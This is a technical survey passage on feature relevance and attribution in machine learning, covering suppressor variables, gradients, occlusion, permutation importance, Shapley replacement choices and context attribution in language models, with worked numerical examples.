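Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, use a framework by Williams and Beer that splits the information two features carry about Y into four parts. Each feature may have unique information that the other lacks. Some information may be shared, so that either feature provides it, and some may be synergistic, available only from the two together. The parts are related to the standard quantities by

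I(X1; Y) = unique to X1 + shared,

I(X1; Y | X2) = unique to X1 + synergistic.

Knowing X2 in advance thus removes the shared part of what X1 has to offer and adds the synergistic part. For two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the split in bits is:

| Target | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
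| Y = X1, with X2 a copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of the OR or AND network, independent features | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The first two rows follow from the equations. The third needs a further definition, because the standard quantities don't determine all four parts. Researchers have proposed several. Wollstadt and colleagues use one that defines the unique information of X1 as the lowest value I(X1; Y | X2) can take in any data where each feature alone has the same relation to Y as in the original data. In the OR network, x1 and x2 have identical relations to the output, so these alternatives include data where the two are copies of each other. There the value is zero, so neither feature has any unique information under this definition.

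Wollstadt and colleagues then define a feature's relevance as its unique plus its synergistic information, given the features already selected. If two features are copies, only the one selected first is relevant. They test the definition on a system in which Y depends on a hidden signal. X1 is that signal plus a little noise, X2 is a poorer measurement of the signal, and the third feature is the noise in X1. Their algorithm selects X1 first, then the noise, and leaves out X2. The noise alone carries no information about Y, but subtracting it from X1 recovers the hidden signal.

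Whether pure noise should count as relevant depends on what someone wants to know. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may ask whether a biomarker is associated with the disease, whether it is needed for the best prediction given all the others, or whether a chosen few of the others could replace it. Each question needs its own score. Training a model on the biomarker alone addresses the first question, and retraining the full model without it addresses the second. A difference in accuracy shows dependence if the models are the best possible ones, but finding no difference may not show independence. For example, a feature that affects only how widely Y varies does not change accuracy measured by squared error.

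### Suppressor variables and the statistical association property

The noise feature in that system is a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A marker in the body indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses the disease better than one that uses only the marker. But a clinician who learns that sex is important to the model may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

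To prevent such conclusions, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want attribution methods to have the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores, beyond what chance would produce, only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be right, and it doesn't specify how large the score should be.

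Their Example A shows how far a good model can depart from it. The target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the target plus noise, X1 = Y + H1, and the second is noise only, X2 = H2. The noise terms are normally distributed, with variances of, say, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5 and a correlation c = 0.8. X2 is independent of Y, but it reveals a good deal about H1, for which the best estimate is

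(c s1 / s2) X2 ≈ 1.01 X2.

Subtracting 1.01 X2 from X1 reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.29. A classifier that uses the sign of X1 is wrong about 13 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for one that uses the sign of X1 − 1.01 X2. The weights of this second classifier, which is the best one, are (0.70, −0.71) when scaled to length 1, so the uninformative suppressor gets about as much weight as the informative feature.

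Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the scores that popular methods give in this example. With the numbers above, their formulas yield:

| Method | What it measures | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in output per unit of the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence plot | slope of the average output as the feature varies | 0.70 | −0.71 |
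| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |

The other methods that Haufe and colleagues list as violating the property are:

- LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input
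- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass scores backwards through the network
- Shapley values, including the SHAP method with either marginal or conditional replacement
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision.

In Example A, the nearest point to (1, 0) on the decision boundary is about (0.51, 0.50), so about half of the change needed to reach the boundary is to the suppressor. Keeping only the top-ranked features wouldn't solve the problem either, because with other variances the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's.

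Permutation importance can even give a positive score to a feature that is useless in every context. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, X1 is independent of Y, X2 is a copy of X1, and the model computes X1 − X2, which is always zero on the unshuffled data. Shuffling X1 means it no longer matches X2, and this triples the model's squared error.

Some methods give the suppressor in Example A, X2, a score of zero. The Pattern method scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. For X2, the covariance with X1 contributes 0.70 × 0.51 ≈ 0.36 and its own variance contributes −0.71 × 0.5 ≈ −0.36, so the two cancel. Methods like this give the suppressor no score because they use the correlations in the data as well as the model. Pattern was designed for linear models, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025)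 extends the idea to non-linear models and individual inputs. The extended method gave fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of artificial images.

### What the model depends on

The gradient still describes the model correctly. If X1 stays fixed and X2 rises by one unit, the output of the best classifier falls by 0.71. An explanation of what the function depends on should therefore include X2.

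Under the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. In Example A, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (1, 0) differ only in the suppressor, X2, and the outputs are about −0.01 and 0.70. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for X2, which the statistical association property forbids, so no method can satisfy both.

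The usual way to settle such conflicts is to ask what the explanation is for. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal replacement for explaining the model and conditional replacement for exploring the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* supports this with an experiment on gene-activity data. For a sparse model, trained to favour using few features, Shapley values with conditional replacement recovered more of the true features than those with marginal replacement. Marginal replacement also did better when the model spread its weight over correlated features. But conditional replacement does not solve the problem of suppressors, since it also gives X2 a non-zero score in Example A. A method can therefore be true to the data in this sense without having the statistical association property.

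Haufe and colleagues reply that people who ask for explanations usually want more than a description of the function. They illustrate this with Example B, in which X2 is independent of Y and X1 = Y − X2. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. Suppose Y = 1 and X2 = 3, so that X1 = −2. If X2 rises to 5 in the world, X1 falls to −4 and the output is still 1. But if an analyst changes only the entry for X2 in the table, the output becomes −2 + 5 = 3, so the output depends on the entry even though it doesn't depend on the quantity the entry records.

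If a hiring model puts weight on applicants' sex, an auditor can't tell why from the weight alone. The model may be using an association between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, such as a test score. In the second case, deleting the sex column would make the decisions depend on sex when they did not before, just as dropping X2 in Example B leaves Y − X2.

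Watermarks on images raise a similar doubt. *Feature salience* (2026) considers models that have learned to cancel out a watermark that carries no information about the label. These models did equally well on images with and without the watermark, so they had not learned a shortcut. If an attribution method highlights the watermark in such a model, the result looks the same as it would for a model that had learned a shortcut.

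Haufe and colleagues also argue that all the common purposes of attribution presuppose the statistical association property. This is convincing for scientific discovery, where a suppressor would be a false lead, and for choosing treatments, since changing a suppressor does not affect the disease. It is less convincing for removing unused columns, a purpose they also mention. In Example A, a developer who removed X2 because its score was zero would raise the error from 3 to 13 percent.

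The property is also very sensitive to small associations. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly independent of the target. If X2 contained even a trace of Y, a weight as large as −0.71 would no longer violate the property, although almost all of that weight would still cancel noise.

### Interactions and causal knowledge

In the XOR example, each feature on its own is independent of the target. A method with the statistical association property would therefore have to give a score of zero to X1 and X2, even though together they determine the target. For this reason, Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. They want to use other features as context without again counting suppressors as relevant, and they argue that this requires causal knowledge.

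Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes (15 percent of them) and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But among patients with a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 87 percent for those who ate 40 grams, 21 percent for 60 grams and 1 percent for 80 grams, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. A score that treats the reading as known context therefore makes carbohydrate look protective. Statisticians call this collider bias, since the reading is a common effect of breakfast and diabetes.

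Martin and Haufe set the context instead of observing it. If someone sets the glucose reading to 130 by hand, it carries no information about the patient, and the probability of diabetes is 15 percent whatever the patient ate. Carbohydrate therefore gets a score of zero. Knowing the size of the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and the method assigns that gain to glucose. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it look protective. The new scores had the correct sign.

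The method gives a score of zero to any feature that has no open path to the target in the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The XOR features are causes of their target, so they can still receive credit. Strictly speaking, this violates the original property in the XOR case, but the original property gave the wrong answer there. To use the method, someone must know or infer the causal graph, and the method assumes that no common causes are missing from it. It also doesn't suit images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of features.

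### Testing for dependence within each class

*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, presented by Reimers, Runge and Denzler at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2020, proposes a statistical test on data for whether a classifier uses a feature. Any feature typical of a class will correlate with a good classifier's predictions, whether or not the classifier uses it. The test therefore compares only examples with the same true label, and a feature counts as relevant if it and the prediction are still dependent within that group. The argument rests on Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or they share a cause. The prediction comes after the feature, so it can't cause the feature. If the true label is their only common cause, any dependence that remains when the label is fixed must mean that the feature influences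 the prediction.

They tried this on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns of pixels appeared in every box and in no cross. The network had a single filter, so it could detect only one of these patterns, but all seven correlated almost perfectly with the output. The test gave p < 0.001 for the pattern that matched the filter and p-values from 0.38 to 0.98 for the other six.

The test also works for features that are not themselves part of the input, such as the position of an object in a photograph. For one network that recognizes 80 kinds of object, vertical position was relevant to 51 kinds and horizontal position to only 10, which makes sense because training had included randomly mirrored images. The negative results are harder to interpret. In 120 photographs of two sparrow species, the test found no sign that a classifier used the size or colour of the markings that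 birdwatchers rely on to tell the species apart, but a sample that small could easily miss a weak dependence.

The test fails when predictions are perfect. If the OR network's output always equals the true label, the output doesn't vary among examples with the same label, so the test classifies x1 and x2 as irrelevant, along with x3. The test does worse on Example A, where it reverses the relevance of the suppressor, X2. Among examples with the same label, the best classifier's output is independent of X2, so the test classifies X2 as irrelevant despite its weight of −0.71. For a classifier that uses only X1, the test classifies X2 as relevant because X2 is correlated with the noise in X1. The assumption about common causes fails for both classifiers, since X1 and X2 share a source of noise as well as any influence of the label.

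## Changing one feature at a time

Tests on recorded data can only suggest that a feature influences a network's output. Anyone who can run the network can check directly by changing one feature, leaving the others alone, and comparing the outputs. These checks differ in how much they change the feature, whether they use one input or many, and how many times they run the network.

### The slope at the input

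The smallest possible change gives the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂x1, ..., ∂f/∂xd at the input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the weights. An image classifier is far from linear, but its class score is approximately linear close to any one image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses this approximation to draw a map of an image in which each pixel's brightness is the absolute value of its slope. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

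Computing the slopes for every feature takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are. The maps also carry some information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained their network only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner.

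A steep slope doesn't mean that a feature contributed much to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x1 + 10 x2.

The slopes show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. A variant called gradient × input calculates these contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value, which implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

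### Removing one feature

Instead of nudging a feature, we can remove it. The effect of removing feature i is

f(x) − f(x with xi replaced by its baseline value).

Researchers usually call this occlusion when they cover part of an image, and leave-one-out when they delete a word or a passage. The result depends on the replacement value, which is zero in the examples here.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the top label was "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel affected the output most. Part of an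 image can therefore strongly activate a feature inside a network without having the largest effect on the output.

Removing d features one at a time takes d + 1 runs of the network, including one on the intact input. Removing each pixel of a 224 × 224 image this way takes 50,177 runs. Ancona and colleagues report that some methods of this kind take hours for a single image.

Changing the input is slower than computing gradients, but it can show when large gradients are misleading. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that a network classified as a reflex camera with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were above the camera or to its left. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need those areas to recognize the camera.

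Ancona and colleagues explain how the two tests are related. With a baseline of zero, the effect of removing a feature equals the feature's value times the output's average slope as the feature goes from zero to that value, with the other features fixed. Gradient × input instead uses the slope at the feature's actual value. The two tests agree if the slope is constant and can differ greatly if it isn't.

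### Saturation

A function is saturated at an input if it has levelled off there. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

at x = 1. The slope is 5 exp(−5), or about 0.03, so the gradient makes x look almost irrelevant. But moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.99, and x is the only feature there is.

Real networks saturate too. Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random photographs and brightened each one from black in steps. The score for the predicted class levelled off before full brightness for every photograph, and at about a fifth of full brightness for most. Activity in the network's inner layers also levelled off. The researchers suggest that gradients for important features shrink after the network has learned those features well, because the input then lies far from the point where the decision would change. If so, gradients should be small on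 the images that a network classifies most confidently.

Removing the feature works in the one-feature example because going back to x = 0 crosses the steep part of the curve. It stops working when two features share the same curve. For example, f = 1 − exp(−5(x1 + x2)) is just below 1 at (1, 1). Removing x1 lowers the output by only 0.007, to 0.993, and removing x2 instead has the same effect.

The OR network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), is an extreme version of this. At the test input (1, 1, 1), the quantity inside the ReLU is −1. Small changes to x1 or x2 keep it negative, so both gradients are 0. Setting either feature to 0 raises the quantity only to 0, and the output is still 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so both leave-one-out effects are also 0. The feature x3, which has no influence on the output anywhere, gets the same scores. Shrikumar and colleagues use this case to argue that neither gradients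 nor single removals assign importance to features that have saturated an output.

In the AND network, f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the quantity inside the ReLU is 1 at the test input, so the gradients with respect to x1 and x2 are both 1. Setting either feature to 0 gives ReLU(0) = 0, so each feature has a leave-one-out effect of 1. The effects sum to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call such results a common pitfall of removal. The effects are too small when features can substitute for each other and too large when the output requires them together.

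Whether this is an error depends on what the numbers are meant to measure. They are wrong as shares of the output, because they should sum to 1 but sum to 0 for the OR network and 2 for the AND network. They do measure sensitivity correctly, since changing x1 alone would not change the OR network's output at this input but would change the AND network's output completely.

### Small and large patches

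We could also treat x1 and x2 as a single feature, like a patch of an image, and remove them together. The output then falls from 1 to 0 in both networks, so the patch has an effect of 1. The separate effects of x1 and x2 sum to 0 in the OR network and to 2 in the AND network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that, in general, a patch's score includes the separate effects of its pixels and the effects of their interactions.

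The size of the patch can therefore change which parts of an image appear to matter. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only for the larger squares. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared masks from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chose 35 × 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one, which is a judgment about how the maps look. Any one size is hard to defend as correct, because a small patch misses an object that the network can recognize from several of its parts, and a large patch cannot show which part of the covered area made the difference.

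Ancona and colleagues measured how much is lost by testing features one at a time. They removed random groups of features and compared the change in output with the sum of the group members' scores, using 100 random groups of each size per input and about a thousand inputs per dataset. Leave-one-out scores match the change perfectly by definition when the group has one feature, but the correlation fell steadily in every experiment as the groups grew. They also prove that none of the methods they studied can match the joint effects for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. One of their networks, a shallow one that classified film reviews, behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing to the output almost independently of the others.

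In another test, they deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Deleting pixels in leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from the baseline, had the larger effect. They attribute this to the pixels in the empty middle of the zero, which matter as a group although no single one matters much.

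### Tests over many inputs

Permutation importance extends the removal test from one input to a whole dataset. It takes a column of the data, shuffles its values among the rows and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. For n rows with labels yk and a loss L, the score of feature i is

(1/n) Σ [L(yk, f(xk with xi taken from a random row)) − L(yk, f(xk))].

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, credit permutation importance to Breiman (2001) and place it in the same family as occlusion. Occlusion replaces a feature with a single baseline value and measures the change in output for one input. Permutation importance replaces the feature with values from other rows and measures the change in loss over the dataset. With 20 columns, 10,000 rows and five shuffles of each column, it requires a million model runs, plus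 10,000 for the original predictions.

Because the score measures accuracy, it can be zero for a feature that constantly changes the output. If a model adds a column of pure noise to an otherwise good prediction, shuffling the column replaces the noise with other noise, so the average error stays the same. The score can also be close to zero for a rare but decisive feature, such as a past bankruptcy when only one loan applicant in a hundred has had one. Shuffling that column changes only about 2 percent of its entries, so the share of wrong decisions can rise by at most about 2 percentage points.

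A feature passes a stricter global test if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. In *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) call such features useful. If every combination of feature values can occur, the useful features are exactly the strongly relevant ones in the sense of John and colleagues, with the network's output as the target.

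A feature can appear in a model's formula without being useful. In an example from Capdevielle and Cifuentes, a classifier with five yes-or-no features accepts an input if it meets four conditions:

- x1 or not x2 or x5
- x2 or x3 or x4
- not x2 or x4 or not x5
- not x1 or not x2 or x5.

The top and bottom conditions differ only in x1, and together they amount to "not x2 or x5", so x1 never affects the output. The classifier simplifies to "x4 and x5" when x2 holds and "x3 or x4" when it doesn't.

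One pair of inputs is enough to prove that a feature is useful, but proving that it is useless requires ruling out every pair, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of inputs. Fixing a useless feature at any value leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so checking whether a feature is useless is closely related to checking whether two models are equivalent, which is hard for large networks. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also score a feature's usefulness by counting the inputs at which changing the feature can change the output. In the example above, x2 and x4 each score 16 out of 32 inputs, x3 and x5 each score 8, and x1 scores 0. For decision trees, their algorithm computes the score in time that grows with the square of the tree's size.

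We can apply the global tests to the OR and AND networks by treating the eight inputs as equally likely and each network's own output as the label. In the OR network, x1 affects the output only when x2 = 0, which is true for half of the inputs. Shuffling changes the value of x1 half of the time, so a quarter of the outputs become wrong. In the AND network, x1 affects the output only when x2 = 1, so shuffling it also makes a quarter of the outputs wrong.

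| Test | x1 and x2 in the OR network | x1 and x2 in the AND network | x3 in either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1, 1) | 0 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect at (1, 1, 1) | 0 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0 |
| Inputs at which changing the feature changes the output | 4 of 8 each | 4 of 8 each | 0 of 8 |

The global tests separate x1 and x2 from x3 in the OR network because they also cover other inputs, such as (1, 0, 1), where removing x1 changes the output. They don't explain why the output is 1 at (1, 1, 1).

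### Deleting passages from a prompt

When a language model answers a question from retrieved documents, developers can find out which documents the answer depends on by deleting one at a time and measuring how probable the original answer remains. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, what colour a certain ceramic coating turns when heated. The prompt contained 12 short passages, and only the seventh was about the coating. The model correctly answered that it turns blue. They then kept this answer fixed and measured its log-probability with each passage deleted in turn. Deleting the seventh passage lowered the log-probability the most.

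Testing twelve passages takes only 13 runs, but the same prompt has several hundred words, and testing each word would take several hundred runs. Liaw and colleagues list shortcuts that developers already have, including gradients, simpler models fitted to the results of random deletions, and smaller language models that stand in for the large one. These are fast but not guaranteed to be accurate, and gradients can underestimate the effect of a deletion for the same reason as in the saturation example.

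Liaw and colleagues propose a method with a guarantee. They give each passage a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which they apply by gradually masking the model's attention to the passage. This makes the log-probability of the answer a smooth function of the weights, and lets them write the effect of removing a passage as a Taylor series. One backward pass gives the linear term for every passage at once. For the higher terms, the method changes all the weights together in a random direction and computes how the gradient changes. Repeating this in several directions recovers each passage's own term, because the influence of the other passages cancels out on average. The method tests the few passages with the least certain estimates by actually removing them.

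The guarantee requires the function to be stable, which means that the terms of the series must shrink quickly as their order rises, however long the prompt is. Under that assumption, the method estimates all the leave-one-out effects to within an error proportional to ε, with 99 percent probability, in a number of calls proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε.

For ε = 0.01, this expression is about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. But the constant factor is unknown, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes higher derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method that queries the model in this way can do better by more than a constant factor.

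There is still little evidence that language models are stable. In the 12-passage example, the estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, after the seventh passage had been set aside for exact testing. That example used one prompt and one small model, and Liaw and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. A faster estimate also has the same limits as the quantity it estimates. If two passages had both mentioned the blue coating, deleting either one alone might have had almost no effect, and an accurate estimate would also have been close to zero.

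Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, avoid the extra calls on new questions. They work with language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and they split each document into units such as sentences and table rows. On about 45,000 training questions, they computed how much deleting each unit lowered the probability of the model's chosen answer, then trained a linear formula to predict these effects from the model's attention to each unit. On a new question, the formula adds 2 to 7 percent to the model's running time, while actual leave-one-out is 33 to 36 times slower.

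On 3,279 test questions, the formula was better than leave-one-out at finding the passages that people had marked as evidence, even though it was trained only on leave-one-out effects. The two were about equal on questions where deleting a single unit could change the prediction a lot. The formula did better on the rest, which included questions whose documents stated the evidence twice and questions the model could answer without the document. But Cheng and colleagues were looking for evidence for the right answer, whatever the model answered, rather than for what influenced the model. When the model can answer a question from memory, a leave-one-out effect near zero may accurately reflect how little the document influenced its answer.

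## What to put in place of a removed feature

The effect of removing a feature depends on what replaces it. In the AND network at (1, 1, 1), x1 has a leave-one-out effect of 1 with a baseline of 0, but a baseline of 1 would leave the input unchanged and give an effect of 0. Researchers disagree about which replacement to use.

### Fixed values, filled-in images and random draws

The simplest replacement is a fixed baseline, such as zero, a grey patch or the average of a column. With images, analysts also blur the region, add noise to it or shuffle its pixels. A blurred region looks more natural than a grey one, but it keeps some of the information, such as colours and rough shapes.

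Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with something plausible. This can put back the feature the analyst removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. If an analyst removes the background, the inpainting model fills it with more snow, so the output hardly changes and the snow looks irrelevant.

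Instead of choosing one replacement, we can draw many at random and average the outputs. Let S be the set of features we keep, with values xS, and let R be the rest. The expected output when we keep only S is then one of these:

- fixed baseline: v(S) = f(xS, x'R)
- marginal replacement: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]
- conditional replacement: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR) | XS = xS].

Suppose we keep a loan applicant's age, 22, and replace the years of employment. Marginal replacement draws from all applicants, so it may produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Conditional replacement draws only from values plausible at 22. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are equivalent only when the features are independent of each other.

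Marginal draws are easy because we can copy values from other rows of the data. Conditional draws require a model of how the features vary together, since few rows match a given applicant exactly. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes training a model either to fill in the missing features or to predict the expected output directly.

### A copy that the network ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how much the choice matters. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. In the data, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

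| Features kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal replacement, keeping x2 = 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2. Under conditional replacement, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the expected output rises to 1 and x2 counts as informative, even though the model never uses it. The conditional column has the same values for x1 and x2, so we can't use any score computed from it to determine which of the two the model uses.

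Correlated features also change the results for the small networks. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing x1 at the input (1, 1, 1) lowers the expected output by these amounts:

| Replacement for x1 | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, x1 and x2 independent | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, x1 always equal to x2 | 0 | 0 |

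In the bottom row, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so x1 appears unnecessary even in the AND network, which needs both features. None of the replacements gives x1 any effect in the OR network.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish the applicant's real income from the number in the income field. The real income may be causally linked to the applicant's other traits, but the output depends only on the numbers in the fields. To find the effect of one field, we should set it by intervention and leave the other fields as they usually are, which is what marginal replacement does. This argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. The creators of SHAP, a popular attribution package, originally aimed for conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues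 think the marginal expectations were the right quantity to compute.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tests the ignored-feature problem on health survey data from 25,535 people. Its linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. Scores based on conditional replacement still gave BMI some of the credit. This could help an auditor, since a high score for an excluded feature such as ethnicity would suggest that other features are acting as proxies for it.

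The same paper compares the two on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from marginal replacement. This supports marginal replacement for someone who wants to change the model's output, but the test favours it because the researchers changed features one at a time without changing related ones, which a real applicant may not be able to do.

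The case for conditional replacement starts from the fact that marginal draws can create impossible inputs. Consider another model for the copied-feature data,

h(x1, x2) = x1 + 10(x1 − x2).

Because x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, h returns the same output as f for every real input. But h(0, 1) is −10 and h(1, 0) is 11, so with marginal replacement, the expected output is 6 when we keep only x1 = 1 and −4.5 when we keep only x2 = 1. Both values depend on inputs that never occur. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) explains that a dishonest developer could exploit this. Earlier researchers had shown that retraining a model to change only its outputs on unrealistic inputs can alter its explanations without changing its decisions on real inputs.

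Someone who wants to be true to the model can reply that h differs from f. If a clerk mistypes one of the two entries, h will return a wildly wrong answer and f may not. Whether that matters depends on whether such inputs could reach the model.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, find that marginal replacement makes explanations depend on irrelevant model behaviour and that conditional replacement makes them depend too much on the data. Their compromise keeps the intervention but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. This doesn't help when one feature is an exact copy of another. If we keep x2 = 1, the only realistic input is (1, 1), so the feature the model ignores gets credit again. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead draws the replacements from an explicit causal model of the inputs.

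### Inputs unlike the training data

A network learns from real inputs, and its output for very different ones, called out-of-distribution inputs, may be close to arbitrary. If an image classifier responded to scattered black pixels with "dog", blacking out parts of a dog photograph could leave the "dog" score high whatever those parts contained. More often, the unfamiliar input lowers the score, which makes the removed part look more important than it was.

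The same problem affects permutation importance, which shuffles a column. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. They measured the resulting error with simulated data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 all had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important.

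When all the features were independent, random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. The researchers then gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 training examples, the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

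This happens because the models have to extrapolate. Shuffling x1 pairs high values of x1 with low values of x2, a combination almost absent from the training data. A decision tree predicts these cases by averaging the training examples its branches lead to, which may be far away. A linear model continues in a straight line, which was correct here only because the true relationship was also linear. Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among similar rows, or removing it and training a new model.

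Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer three more replacement methods. One is a conditional version of permutation importance, another uses knockoffs, which are synthetic columns that imitate the original columns' correlations, and the third changes each feature only within a restricted range. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

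### Retraining after removal

From 2018, researchers comparing attribution methods for images tried to avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes one such test, ROAR (remove and retrain). An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. Researchers then replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

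Their results with random pixels show why they thought retraining was necessary. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their network was right 76.68 percent of the time. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore happened because the altered images were unfamiliar to it, not because information was missing.

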